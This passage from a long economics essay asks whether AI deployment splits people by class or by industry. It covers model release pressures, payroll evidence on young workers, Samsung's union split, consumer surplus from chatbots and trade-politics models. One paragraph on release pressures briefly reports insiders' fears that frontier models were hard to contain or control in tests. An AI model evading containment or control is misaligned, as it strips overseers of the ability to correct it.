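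Dividing people into capital and labour works poorly near the top of the income distribution, where many of the people who decide how companies use AI live on income from both work and wealth. It works better for most other people, whose savings are too small to make up for what they would lose if income shifted from wages to profits. Pension savers also seldom have a say in how companies use AI, because fund managers usually vote on their behalf.

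Krugman worries about uneven ownership partly for political reasons. If everyone owned the same number of shares, higher profits would return to the people whose wages had fallen. Because a few people own most of the shares, the shift from wages to profits increases their wealth and political influence, which he calls a slide into oligarchy. His argument suggests a narrower account of class conflict, with a small group of very large owners on one side and most workers and small owners on the other.

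### Why do AI developers release their models?

AI developers decide when to release a model and what to charge for it, and those decisions limit what every other employer can do. Rivalry explains much of the speed at which they release models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that comparable rival models arrive more than once every two weeks. In the 12 weeks after such a release, an existing model loses on average about 57% of its market share. These models were already losing about 5% of their share each week, which would add up to about 45% over the same period, so most of the loss isn't the effect of that one rival.

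Price competition adds to the pressure. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model. Taboga reports that American developers responded partly by releasing models that anyone could download. They answered Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a quick series of new products. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

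Investors also need the developers to sell access to their models. Anthropic owes about $41 billion a year on four-fifths of its infrastructure commitments, even if it keeps its best model off the market. According to a press report that Peterson cites, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it would take in from 2026 to 2030. Neither company can easily afford to leave an expensive model unused for long.

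Safety concerns create pressure against release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, because the models were hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees who knew what release would mean feared that executives would put profits first.

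OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Delays that cost a company money are better evidence than such promises. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected partners. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that these included its competitors Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic made a wider release conditional on safeguards. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would probably not have given them early access, though Google's owner is also an investor in Anthropic.

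A developer can face all of these pressures without wanting to weaken workers. It might still design its products to replace staff because employers will pay for that, but then the motive is the customers'. The employees in Mills's report also fit a class account poorly. They distrust their bosses, but their complaint is about danger to the public, not their pay or jobs.

Holding models back could also create a new conflict between owners. Mills reports that some people see a solution in keeping the most powerful models inside the AI companies and giving outsiders access only through finished products. The developers would then compete more directly with firms that now buy their models. This already happens in software, where Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, competes with Cursor, Replit and other tools that run on Anthropic's models. When programmers complained in 2026 that one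 of those models had got worse, some suspected Anthropic of diverting computing power to newer projects, which the company denied.

### Do owners need to agree?

A defender of the class account can accept all these conflicts and reply that owners don't have to agree to behave alike. If every employer would rather pay less for labour, each will use AI to do so when it can, and workers will face the same pressure everywhere. They lose the wages whichever owners keep the savings. This reply defends the distribution claim well, but it makes the alliance claim unnecessary, because firms that are only competing would behave in the same way.

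Employers have sometimes agreed with one another too. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that masters were always in "a sort of tacit, but constant and uniform combination" to keep wages from rising. He thought employers could combine more easily than workers because there were fewer of them, and could hold out longer in a dispute because they had savings to live on. The law at the time also banned workers' combinations but not employers'.

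Competition for customers doesn't stop employers from cooperating against their staff. Between about 2005 and 2009, Silicon Valley companies including Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe secretly agreed not to recruit one another's employees, even as Apple and Google were becoming bitter rivals in smartphones. The US Justice Department took action in 2010, and the four companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of about 64,000 workers. The economist Matthew Gibson estimated that the agreements had lowered salaries at the companies involved by 5.6%.

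The case also shows how fragile such cooperation can be. The companies needed explicit agreements because each gained by hiring the others' best engineers. Facebook refused to join, and in late 2010 Google, which was losing engineers to Facebook, gave all its employees a 10% raise. AI developers have since bid against one another for staff even more fiercely. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

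Shared ownership could encourage companies to cooperate without any secret agreement. The fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are together the largest shareholder in almost nine out of ten S&P 500 companies, and Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Emmens and colleagues propose a link between common ownership and automation, which may reflect such investors' interest in low wages. But a fund manager that holds shares in thousands of companies has little reason to study how any one of them hires. Researchers could test whether shared owners discourage competition for workers by tracking pay and AI adoption when two fund managers merge and local employers come to have the same large shareholder.

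## Do workers share one interest in AI?

AI replaces some workers and makes others more valuable, so their interests in it differ. A call-centre agent competes with a chatbot, an engineer earns money by building it, and an electrician wires the data centre that runs it. All three live on wages, but only the agent clearly loses when firms use more AI.

### Workers AI replaces and workers it needs

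Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which building AI takes labour. The simpler version of their model has two kinds of workers. AI can do the jobs of "substitutable" workers, such as call-centre agents and routine coders. "Complementary" workers, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI and also do work elsewhere that AI can't do.

Suppose there are equal numbers of agents and engineers, all earning $40 an hour, and only engineers can build AI. At first, an hour of an engineer's time produces enough AI to do one hour of an agent's work. The AI costs as much as the agent, so firms gain nothing by using it. Then the technology improves, and the same hour produces enough AI to do four hours of an agent's work. Competition between AI developers keeps the price of an hour of AI work at a quarter of an engineer's hourly wage. An agent can't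 charge more than the AI costs, so engineers now earn four times as much as agents.

The table shows what happens to pay if both kinds of work are equally important to the rest of the economy.

| Hours of agents' work that AI does per hour of engineers' work | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's hourly pay | $40 | $20 | $10 |
| Engineer's hourly pay | $40 | $80 | $160 |
| Average hourly pay | $40 | $50 | $85 |
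| Tax on engineers that would keep agents at $40 | 0% | 25% | 19% |
| Tax on engineers that would give both the same pay | 0% | 37.5% | 47% |

These are real wages, so the agents are worse off even after counting any fall in prices. In general, the gap between the two wages is

*w*<sub>C</sub> / *w*<sub>S</sub> = (*AΦ*)^(1/*a*)

where *w*<sub>C</sub> is the complementary worker's wage, *w*<sub>S</sub> is the substitutable worker's, *A* is the productivity of AI development, *a* is the fraction of AI's labour cost that goes to complementary workers, and *Φ* is a number that depends only on *a*. In the example *a* and *Φ* are both 1, so the gap is simply *A*.

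The number of workers of each kind doesn't appear in the formula. If some agents retrain as engineers, their pay rises from $20 to $80, but the remaining agents still earn $20. Having more engineers makes AI cheaper to build, so firms use more of it, and agents face as much competition as before. This holds only while firms are replacing agents. If AI development also needs agents, for instance to check its answers, the gap eventually stops growing. If half of AI's labour cost went to agents, the gap would stop at three to one in this example, and both wages would then rise with output.

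The two groups could both gain from AI if engineers paid enough tax to compensate agents. They would still disagree about how much is enough, as the last two rows of the table show. They might also disagree about competition between AI developers. If one company had a monopoly, it would charge more for AI and firms would use less of it, so agents' pay would fall less and engineers' pay would rise less.

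Like Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the competitive version has no owners who live on profits, so it can't be used to test the distribution claim. Its fuller version adds a third group, including nurses and teachers, who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to develop it. Their pay rises in line with output. A coalition of all workers would therefore have to unite people whose pay was falling, people whose pay was keeping up with the economy and people whose pay was growing faster than it.

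### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for such differences in the records of the American payroll company ADP. They followed firms with a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed jobs grew by about 10% over the same period.

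Firms mostly opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing existing staff. Base pay hardly changed, whereas in Jackson and Kanik's model the whole adjustment comes through wages. Employers rarely cut pay, so someone AI could replace may be more likely to go unhired than to be hired at half the wage.

How people used AI also mattered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to see whether people in each occupation mostly handed tasks over to AI or worked on them with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but was flat or rising in those where they mostly worked with AI. One possible reason is that AI is good at what people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job.

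The fall in young people's employment is better established than its cause. The next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

| What Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
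| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. This could mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt young graduates. But the adjustment could also remove part of AI's real effect, because the jobs AI does best often require a degree. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points at the ADP firms but about 2 points in the nationwide American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

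Timing is another problem. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that almost half of the decline reported in an earlier version of the study had happened by June 2023, when few firms could have reorganised around AI. They blame the sharp rise in American interest rates that began in March 2022, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, but their point about timing is a good one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates.

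Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have partly conceded the point about timing, though. When they controlled for firm-wide changes, the decline became notable only in 2024 (*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, 2026). *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that other factors plausibly caused the early decline. AI is a more plausible cause from 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them. A general slowdown in hiring could also explain part of the gap, since young people depend most on new vacancies, as the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) notes.

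Studies of workers as a whole find small effects. SIEPR describes a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that AI had changed how people spent their time at work but not their employment, hours or earnings. In the United States, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.85 points in the least exposed. A June 2026 study by the expense-management company Ramp found that firms' employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, although growing firms may be more likely to buy it.

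These results are consistent with the payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. If a firm hires five fewer graduates and five more experienced people, its total employment stays the same, even though there are fewer jobs for graduates and more for experienced workers.

### Skill and age

Experiments suggest that AI should help beginners most. SIEPR cites a study of a call centre where an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30%, while the most skilled didn't improve at all.

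AI can make novices more productive while firms hire fewer of them, because higher productivity doesn't guarantee more demand for their work. Suppose a call centre needs to solve 1,300 problems a day and a novice solves ten. It needs 130 novices, or 100 if AI helps each of them solve 13. Novices benefit only if the centre takes on more work or replaces expensive experts with novices, which would hurt the experts. The same AI assistant can therefore put the interests of novices and experts in conflict, or hurt both groups if it becomes good enough to work alone.

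Older workers are also more vulnerable if they do lose their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports Goldman Sachs research on Americans displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work than other displaced workers of their age. For younger people, the gap was about three weeks. In earlier waves of technological change, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as other displaced workers.

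A 24-year-old programmer might want employers to keep hiring beginners, while a 50-year-old colleague might care more about protection from dismissal. A union can demand both, but stronger protection for existing staff may make employers more reluctant to hire.

### The building boom

AI has so far meant more work for many construction workers. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs estimates construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 more since 2022 than the trend in construction as a whole would imply. The bank also counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI.

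Subtracting one figure from the other would not give AI's net effect on jobs. The layoff figure leaves out jobs that companies never advertised or didn't refill, which is where the payroll study found most of the effect. It also includes layoffs that companies may have blamed on AI for convenience. The construction figure is an estimate of growth above trend, not a count of people hired, and the work ends when the building is finished. The two groups are also unlikely to include the same people. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and a laid-off graphic designer would need training to work as an electrician.

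Announced layoffs have also become a poor guide to the current trend. Lichtenberg cites another count in which employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

Building unions have benefited from the data centre boom. NABTU, the federation of North American building trades unions, gained 47,198 members in 2025 and had more than 88,000 new apprentices, a record. Its total membership also reached a record, according to Associated Press' *Data center demand is making bedfellows of construction unions, tech industry*. A union official in central Ohio estimated that data centres accounted for at least 40% of his members' working hours. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years as power plants closed was assembling a class of more than 200.

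Data centres don't explain all of NABTU's growth. It had gained nearly 100,000 members over the previous two years, about the same annual rate, and its president also credits federal subsidies for factories and power lines. Only 11.1% of American construction workers were union members in 2025, according to Construction Executive's *Nearly 90% of U.S. Construction Workers Are Not Union Members* (2026). If Krugman is right that data centres crowd out housing, some builders are losing work to others.

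The plumbers' union leader Mark McManus told Associated Press that if his members refused to build data centres, the centres "would still be getting built". One union's refusal would cost its members their wages without saving any clerk's job, so even a plumber who sympathised with the clerks would have reason to take the work. Competing firms face the same problem. Some building unions also lobby for data centres.

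### Samsung's divided unions

Workers at the same company can also disagree about how to share the profits from AI. Samsung Electronics makes memory chips, which AI data centres have made scarce and expensive. It also makes phones and televisions, which contain memory chips. A rise in chip prices therefore increases the chip division's profits and the device division's costs. *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the chip division made a record operating profit of 142.9 trillion won, while the device division's profit fell from 8 trillion won to 2.1 trillion.

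A wage agreement at Samsung in May gave chip workers bonuses of up to 600 million won (about $400,000) each, while device workers got about 6 million won. Nam (2026), in *Feud deepens between Samsung's device, chip divisions over incentives*, reports that so many device workers joined a rival union in protest that it became the company's second largest, with 28,569 members by mid-July. Another union argued that device workers deserved a share now because profits from devices had paid for past investment in chips.

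The rival union wants the equivalent of 1,000 Samsung shares for each device worker, which Lee reports would cost more than 12 trillion won. That is almost six times what the device division earned in half a year, so most of the money would have to come from chip profits. Shareholders would bear the cost unless the company paid chip workers less, and chip workers have reason to worry that it would.

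Unions at Samsung Electronics bargained jointly earlier in 2026, but in August the largest one, whose members mostly make chips, refused to do so for 2027. It cited a partner's withdrawal from the joint talks and an attempt to have the wage agreement suspended, according to *삼성전자 초기업노조 "내년 공동교섭단 없다"* (황, 2026). *삼성전자 노조, DS·DX로 갈라서나* (권 and 황, 2026) reported that by September the union was planning a vote on limiting membership to chip workers. In November, labour officials said a sixth union was being formed, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026).

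Samsung's unions are fighting over unusually large profits from selling chips, not over AI that replaces their members, so the case may not be typical. But it is a clear counterexample to the alliance claim, because these workers split over a bonus even though they have the same employer and their unions had already negotiated together.

### Could the divisions shrink?

Marx and Engels expected differences between workers to fade. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), they wrote that machinery "obliterates all distinctions of labour" and reduces wages nearly everywhere to the same low level. A modern version of this argument would be that AI affects agents and junior programmers first but will eventually reach engineers, managers and, through robots, electricians. On this view, the workers who gain from AI today are in the same long-run position as those who lose.

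Past automation gives little support to the idea that workers share one interest in AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that it widened wage inequality among American workers between 1980 and 2016, which made their situations less alike. AI could be different because it can do a wide range of work, including much of the programming that goes into AI itself. Engineers could then lose their advantage, since in Jackson and Kanik's model they do well only because AI developers can't do without them.

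Some class theorists also argue that employers create or maintain the divisions among workers. In *Segmented Work, Divided Workers* (1982), the economists David Gordon, Richard Edwards and Michael Reich argued that American employers had organised jobs in ways that kept workers from uniting. Samsung offers some support for this, since it has run the two divisions' finances separately since 2009. The head of the device division rejected extra pay for its staff, saying that rewards should follow business performance. The unions would have had less to fight about if the whole company had shared a single bonus pool.

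But the largest union also chose to bargain alone. The sociologist Edna Bonacich argued in 1972 that better-paid workers often have their own reasons to exclude lower-paid ones, whatever employers want, and Samsung's chip workers seem to fit her argument. Researchers could test whether employers' pay rules cause the splits by comparing companies that pay bonuses from one pool with companies that pay them by division. If the rules are the cause, unions should stay together more often where there is one pool, even when some divisions earn far more than others.

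Payroll data could show whether AI is making workers' situations more alike. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab regularly updates its figures by age and exposure to AI. If the class theorists are right, the gap between young and experienced workers should close because employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs starts to fall too. Dismissals should also rise, since firms can't shrink an experienced workforce quickly just by hiring fewer beginners. If the gap closes because firms go back to hiring graduates instead, the division was temporary, but AI didn't give all workers the same problem.

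The gap between occupations would also have to narrow. Employment or pay would have to weaken in jobs that now look safe, and AI engineers' pay would have to fall back towards that of the people AI replaces. By June 2026 there was little sign of employment or pay weakening in the jobs that looked safe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations with few graduates, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI already extended to workers up to the age of 30. Among workers in their forties, employment had grown about as fast in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

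Even if AI came to threaten almost all workers, they might compete for the remaining jobs instead of acting together. To test whether a shared threat would unite workers, researchers would have to track what their organisations do, such as whether unions in different occupations merge, bargain jointly or support each other's strikes as their members' prospects become more alike.

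## What part do consumers play?

Consumers may end up with most of the savings from AI, whatever owners and workers intend, as they do in Marx's example once every employer has copied the better method. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had kept only about 3% of the total gain from their innovations since 1948, and that the rest had gone to consumers. He compared productivity growth with business profits, reasoning that innovators who kept the value of their ideas would have earned unusually high profits.

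That 3% is a total over many years. An inventor could keep the whole saving for three years, lose it to imitators for the next 97 and still end up with 3%. AI's owners could therefore grow very rich for a while even if their long-run share were only 3%. Nordhaus also didn't separate consumers from workers. When cheaper cloth makes millions of people slightly better off and ruins some weavers, the total doesn't show the weavers' losses separately.

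### What is a free chatbot worth?

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid for something and what they do pay. Suppose four people each want a letter translated and would pay at most $50, $30, $12 and $6. A translator charges $20, so two of them buy, and their surplus is $30 plus $10, or $40. AI then lowers the price to $5. All four now buy, and their surplus rises to $78. The translator has lost $40 of business, the buyers have gained $38, and total spending on translation has halved. Spending figures don't include the buyers' gain, and they leave out even more when the service is free.

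Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure that gain by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for money. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers built a demand curve from the share of people who refused each amount, and the area under it gave an average value of $124.50 a month in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. The March average, multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, comes to $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The growth since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

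These totals depend on a minority of enthusiasts. The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. But 12% of respondents turned down even $500. Counted at $500 each, they would account for $60 of the $124.50 average. Their answers are the hardest to trust, because the question was hypothetical and they gave up no real money by refusing. People also tend to ask for more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.

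Other choices push the estimate down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted no valuation above $500 and included only users aged 18 to 64. They argue that any bias is probably similar in each survey, which makes the growth more reliable than the level. A small survey in December 2024 supports them, since its median was just 52 cents.

Some of this surplus may not belong to people as consumers. Almost half of the users in the survey used AI for work, and a programmer who refuses $500 to give it up may be protecting a salary. The comparison with developers' income also favours the consumer account. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's earlier estimate of $97 billion in surplus for 2024, against about $7 billion in American revenue for four leading developers. But developers such as Anthropic make large losses, so investors are paying for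 some of the free service. That part of the surplus is a transfer from owners to users, and it could shrink when investors seek a return.

### Do firms pass their savings on?

A firm that cuts its costs with AI lowers its prices only if it gains by doing so. In a textbook model that goes back to the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, *N* firms sell the same product, each decides how much to make, and demand falls steadily as the price rises. If AI cuts every firm's cost per unit by a dollar, the price falls by

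*N* / (*N* + 1) dollars

If only one firm gets the saving, the price falls by 1 / (*N* + 1) dollars. A monopolist therefore passes on 50 cents of each dollar saved. If seven rivals all adopt AI, they pass on about 88 cents, but if only one of them does, the price falls by only about 12 cents. Buyers gain most when every seller adopts the technology, which is also when sellers gain least from it.

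Adopters also need a saving to pass on to consumers. Suppose AI can do $10 worth of clerical work and costs its developer $1 to run. A developer with no rivals could charge $9.90, saving the adopter only 10 cents, whereas competition between developers would push the price towards $1.

Competition between developers seems strong. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. One explanation Roodman and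 Bye suggest is that a developer can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Rivals seldom take long to do so. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best freely available models that run on a home computer's graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

Other methods give much slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used the whole range of posted prices instead of the cheapest way to reach a score, and estimated that prices adjusted for quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Other reasonable ways of handling the data put the fall between 29% and 59%. All of it came from better models arriving at similar prices, and the quality-adjusted price index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu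 could not establish whether the cost of a completed task had gone up or down.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different customers. Firms that need only what last year's best model could do now pay very little for it, while firms that always buy the newest model pay about as much as before for a better one, so they may have no savings to pass on to consumers.

There is little evidence on the prices that adopters charge. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) used official accounts to compare 61 American industries. Relative to earlier trends, prices in the industries that used AI most grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in 2022 and 2023 than prices in the rest. Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference, and it is unlikely to be the main reason. Few firms used AI heavily in those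 years, and the war in Ukraine and pandemic shortages were raising the prices of fuel and goods more than those of office services.

European results are mixed as well. The investment writer Larry Swedroe describes a study of 24 EU countries in which producer prices rose 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points less when the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. In *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026) report that Italian firms that use AI expect to raise their prices by less than other firms do. Surveys covering more of Europe have found the reverse. None of these comparisons can rule out that the differences arise because firms using AI sell different things.

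Highfill and Samuels also found that labour's share of costs fell more in the industries that used AI most. Lower prices and a lower labour share can go together. Suppose a product costs $6 in wages and $4 in equipment to make, and sells for $10. AI cuts the wages to $3, and competition cuts the price to $7. The labour share falls from 60% to 43%, but the seller's profit is unchanged and buyers get the whole $3 saving. A falling labour share is therefore poor evidence for the distribution claim unless profits rise too.

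Sellers may also use AI to keep more of the money. In the translation example, a seller who knew each person's limit could charge them $50, $30, $12 and $6, leaving them no surplus. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, found that American firms that hired people to build AI pricing systems later grew faster and became more profitable. But such systems can also lead sellers to undercut one another. PYMNTS's *AI Pricing Isn’t the Enemy Consumers Think It Is* reports on a study of nearly 2,400 Amazon product searches, which found that automated pricing lowers prices in many competitive markets. New firms would add to that pressure. In 2025, start-up growth in industries exposed to AI was about 9 percentage points above its earlier trend, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition*.

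Some buyers have already lost out. Computers normally become cheaper for the power they offer, but KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that they became more expensive in the first half of 2026, partly because of demand for AI equipment.

### Customers who want a person

Customers also influence which jobs firms automate. Suppose they would pay an extra *h* to deal with a human being. A firm that replaces a worker then saves the wage *w* and loses *h* in sales or has to cut its price by that much. With *m* for the machine's cost and *p* for what the firm would pay to have weaker workers, it automates when

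*m* + *h* < *w* + *p*

If a call costs $4 with a person and $1 with AI, a firm that cares only about profit will automate it unless callers value speaking to a person rather than AI at more than $3. Even if AI were free, that threshold would rise only to $4, so a strong enough preference for people would still protect the job.

Surveys suggest that *h* is large. In a 2023 Gartner survey of more than 5,700 customers, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. But people don't always act on such views. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 participants assessed a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they were willing to give up as much money and do as much work to finish it as those who saw the human label. Stuff reported that almost 40% of participants said afterwards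 they would have paid less for an AI story. People may care more about whether a person or an AI handles a disputed mortgage payment, because a short story is a cheap and harmless purchase.

A field experiment on sales calls found a much stronger reaction. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to a call from a chatbot or a person. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as skilled staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, sales fell by about 80%, which suggests that customers objected to dealing with a chatbot rather than to the service it gave.

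Consumers can refuse AI-made products only if they can recognise them, and this is becoming harder. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a December 2026 finding that American adults correctly identified AI images from recent models only 54% of the time, compared with 71% for images from early models. A firm that uses AI to save on illustrators is unlikely to lose buyers who can't tell the difference, unless the law requires it to label the images.

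Some firms have retreated because of quality or public anger. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service. The company kept the assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could always reach one. When the language-learning company Duolingo said in April 2025 that it would stop using contractors for work AI could do, users protested online and its chief executive softened the message. But Duolingo still had about 40% more daily users that summer than a year earlier. The protesters sided with the contractors, but too few customers left to make the policy expensive.

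Consumers' preference for work done by people may also protect fewer jobs than it seems to. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* compares human creative work with handmade goods, for which shoppers have long paid more. Handmade furniture survived as a luxury after factories arrived, but most of the furniture makers' customers bought cheaper factory-made furniture.

### One lost wage and many small savings

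One objection to the consumer account is that consumers and workers are mostly the same people. Cheaper banking won't make up for a clerk losing a job to AI. But the clerk also buys from every other industry that has cut its costs, so the net effect depends on how many industries do this and how many people each one displaces.

Suppose a country has 10 million households, and an industry replaces 1,000 workers with AI. Each of them has to take a job that pays $20,000 a year less. The industry saves $40 million a year and passes all of it on, so the average household saves $4. If 250 industries do the same, each household saves $1,000. The savings add up to $10 billion and the lost wages to $5 billion, so the country as a whole is ahead. But 97.5% of households have gained $1,000, and the other 2.5% are $19,000 worse off. (This leaves out the sales other firms may lose when displaced workers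 spend less.)

Nearly everyone in this country is both a worker and a consumer, but the gains and losses fall on different households. A payment of $500 from each household would fully compensate the displaced workers and leave everyone $500 better off. Without that payment, people's interests depend on how likely they think they are to be among the 2.5% who are displaced. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, about a fifth of AI users thought it at least somewhat likely that their job would be automated. How much people valued the tools was only weakly related to their income and not measurably related to whether they had a degree, so the gains from chatbots don't seem to follow class lines.

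About half of all Americans have no paid job, but most of them still share workers' risks. Children, students and people who care for relatives often live on someone else's wage. Retired people with few savings come closest to being only consumers, because they have no job to lose and own too little to gain from higher profits. Even their gain from falling prices would be limited, because Social Security benefits rise with consumer prices and so would rise more slowly. They gain most from things the consumer price index misses, such as free services.

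### A reason to deploy AI, or only a result?

Consumer demand directly explains some deployment decisions. A developer that releases a free chatbot needs people to choose it for themselves. Demand affects a firm's use of AI in its own operations less directly. A bank's customers seldom ask it to replace its clerks, but they do want low prices and quick answers, and they leave if a rival offers better ones. This is the competition account from the buyer's side, since rivals threaten a firm only if its customers are willing to switch.

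The consumer account is a more serious rival to the class account on who gains. If competition makes firms pass their savings on to customers, workers can lose income without owners receiving it, and the distribution claim is wrong about that industry. The motive claim could still be right. Customers' preferences can even hide the motive, since a firm that wants to replace its staff may keep them because callers insist on a person.

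Researchers could measure how much customers influence deployment by comparing customer-facing and back-office jobs that pay the same and that AI can do equally well. If customers matter, we would expect firms to automate the back-office jobs sooner. Researchers could also study laws that require firms to tell callers when they are talking to a machine. If firms bring back human staff after such a law, customers had been accepting AI partly because they didn't know they were talking to it.

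## Do political fights over AI divide people by class or by industry?

In the American fights over data centres and copyright, people have divided mostly by industry, with companies and unions lobbying together. Debates in parliaments look more like class politics, because left-wing parties tend to treat AI as a threat to workers, while right-wing parties tend to treat it as an opportunity. Trade economists have asked a similar question for decades, since a tariff can set owners against workers or one industry against another. Their answer depends on factor mobility, which is how easily capital or labour can move between industries.

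### Two models from trade economics

A hypothetical country makes clothing and aircraft parts. A batch of clothing takes two hours of labour and one hour of machine time, and an aircraft part takes one hour of labour and two of machine time. Each sells for $30, and an hour of either labour or machine time earns $10. The country then lets in cheap foreign clothing, and the price of a batch falls to $27.

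If workers and machines can move freely, both industries have to pay the same hourly wage, *w*, and the same amount for machine time, *r*. Price equals cost in each industry, so

2*w* + *r* = 27

*w* + 2*r* = 30

Machine time rises to $11, and the wage falls to $8 in both industries because shrinking clothing firms lay off more workers than aircraft firms will hire at the old wage. In 1941, the economists Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson published the general result that trade raises the real income of people who own what a country has in abundance and lowers it for people who own what is scarce. In this country, every worker has reason to want a tariff and every owner to oppose one.

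If neither workers nor machines can move to another industry, clothing firms have 10% less money to pay for them. Clothing workers and their employers both lose, while aircraft workers and their employers earn as much as before and can buy cheaper clothes. Models in which capital, labour or both can't leave their industry are called Ricardo–Viner models.

| Hourly earnings | Before imports | Everyone can move | Nobody can move |
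|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing worker | $10 | $8 | $9 |
| Owner of clothing machines | $10 | $11 | $9 |
| Aircraft worker | $10 | $8 | $10 |
| Owner of aircraft machines | $10 | $11 | $10 |

Real economies lie in between. Hiscox (2001), in *Class Versus Industry Cleavages*, argued that class coalitions become more likely as mobility rises. Economists usually treat immobility as a short-run problem that fades as people retrain and firms replace their machines. Hiscox objected that people can also lobby to avoid having to move.

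### What happened in trade politics

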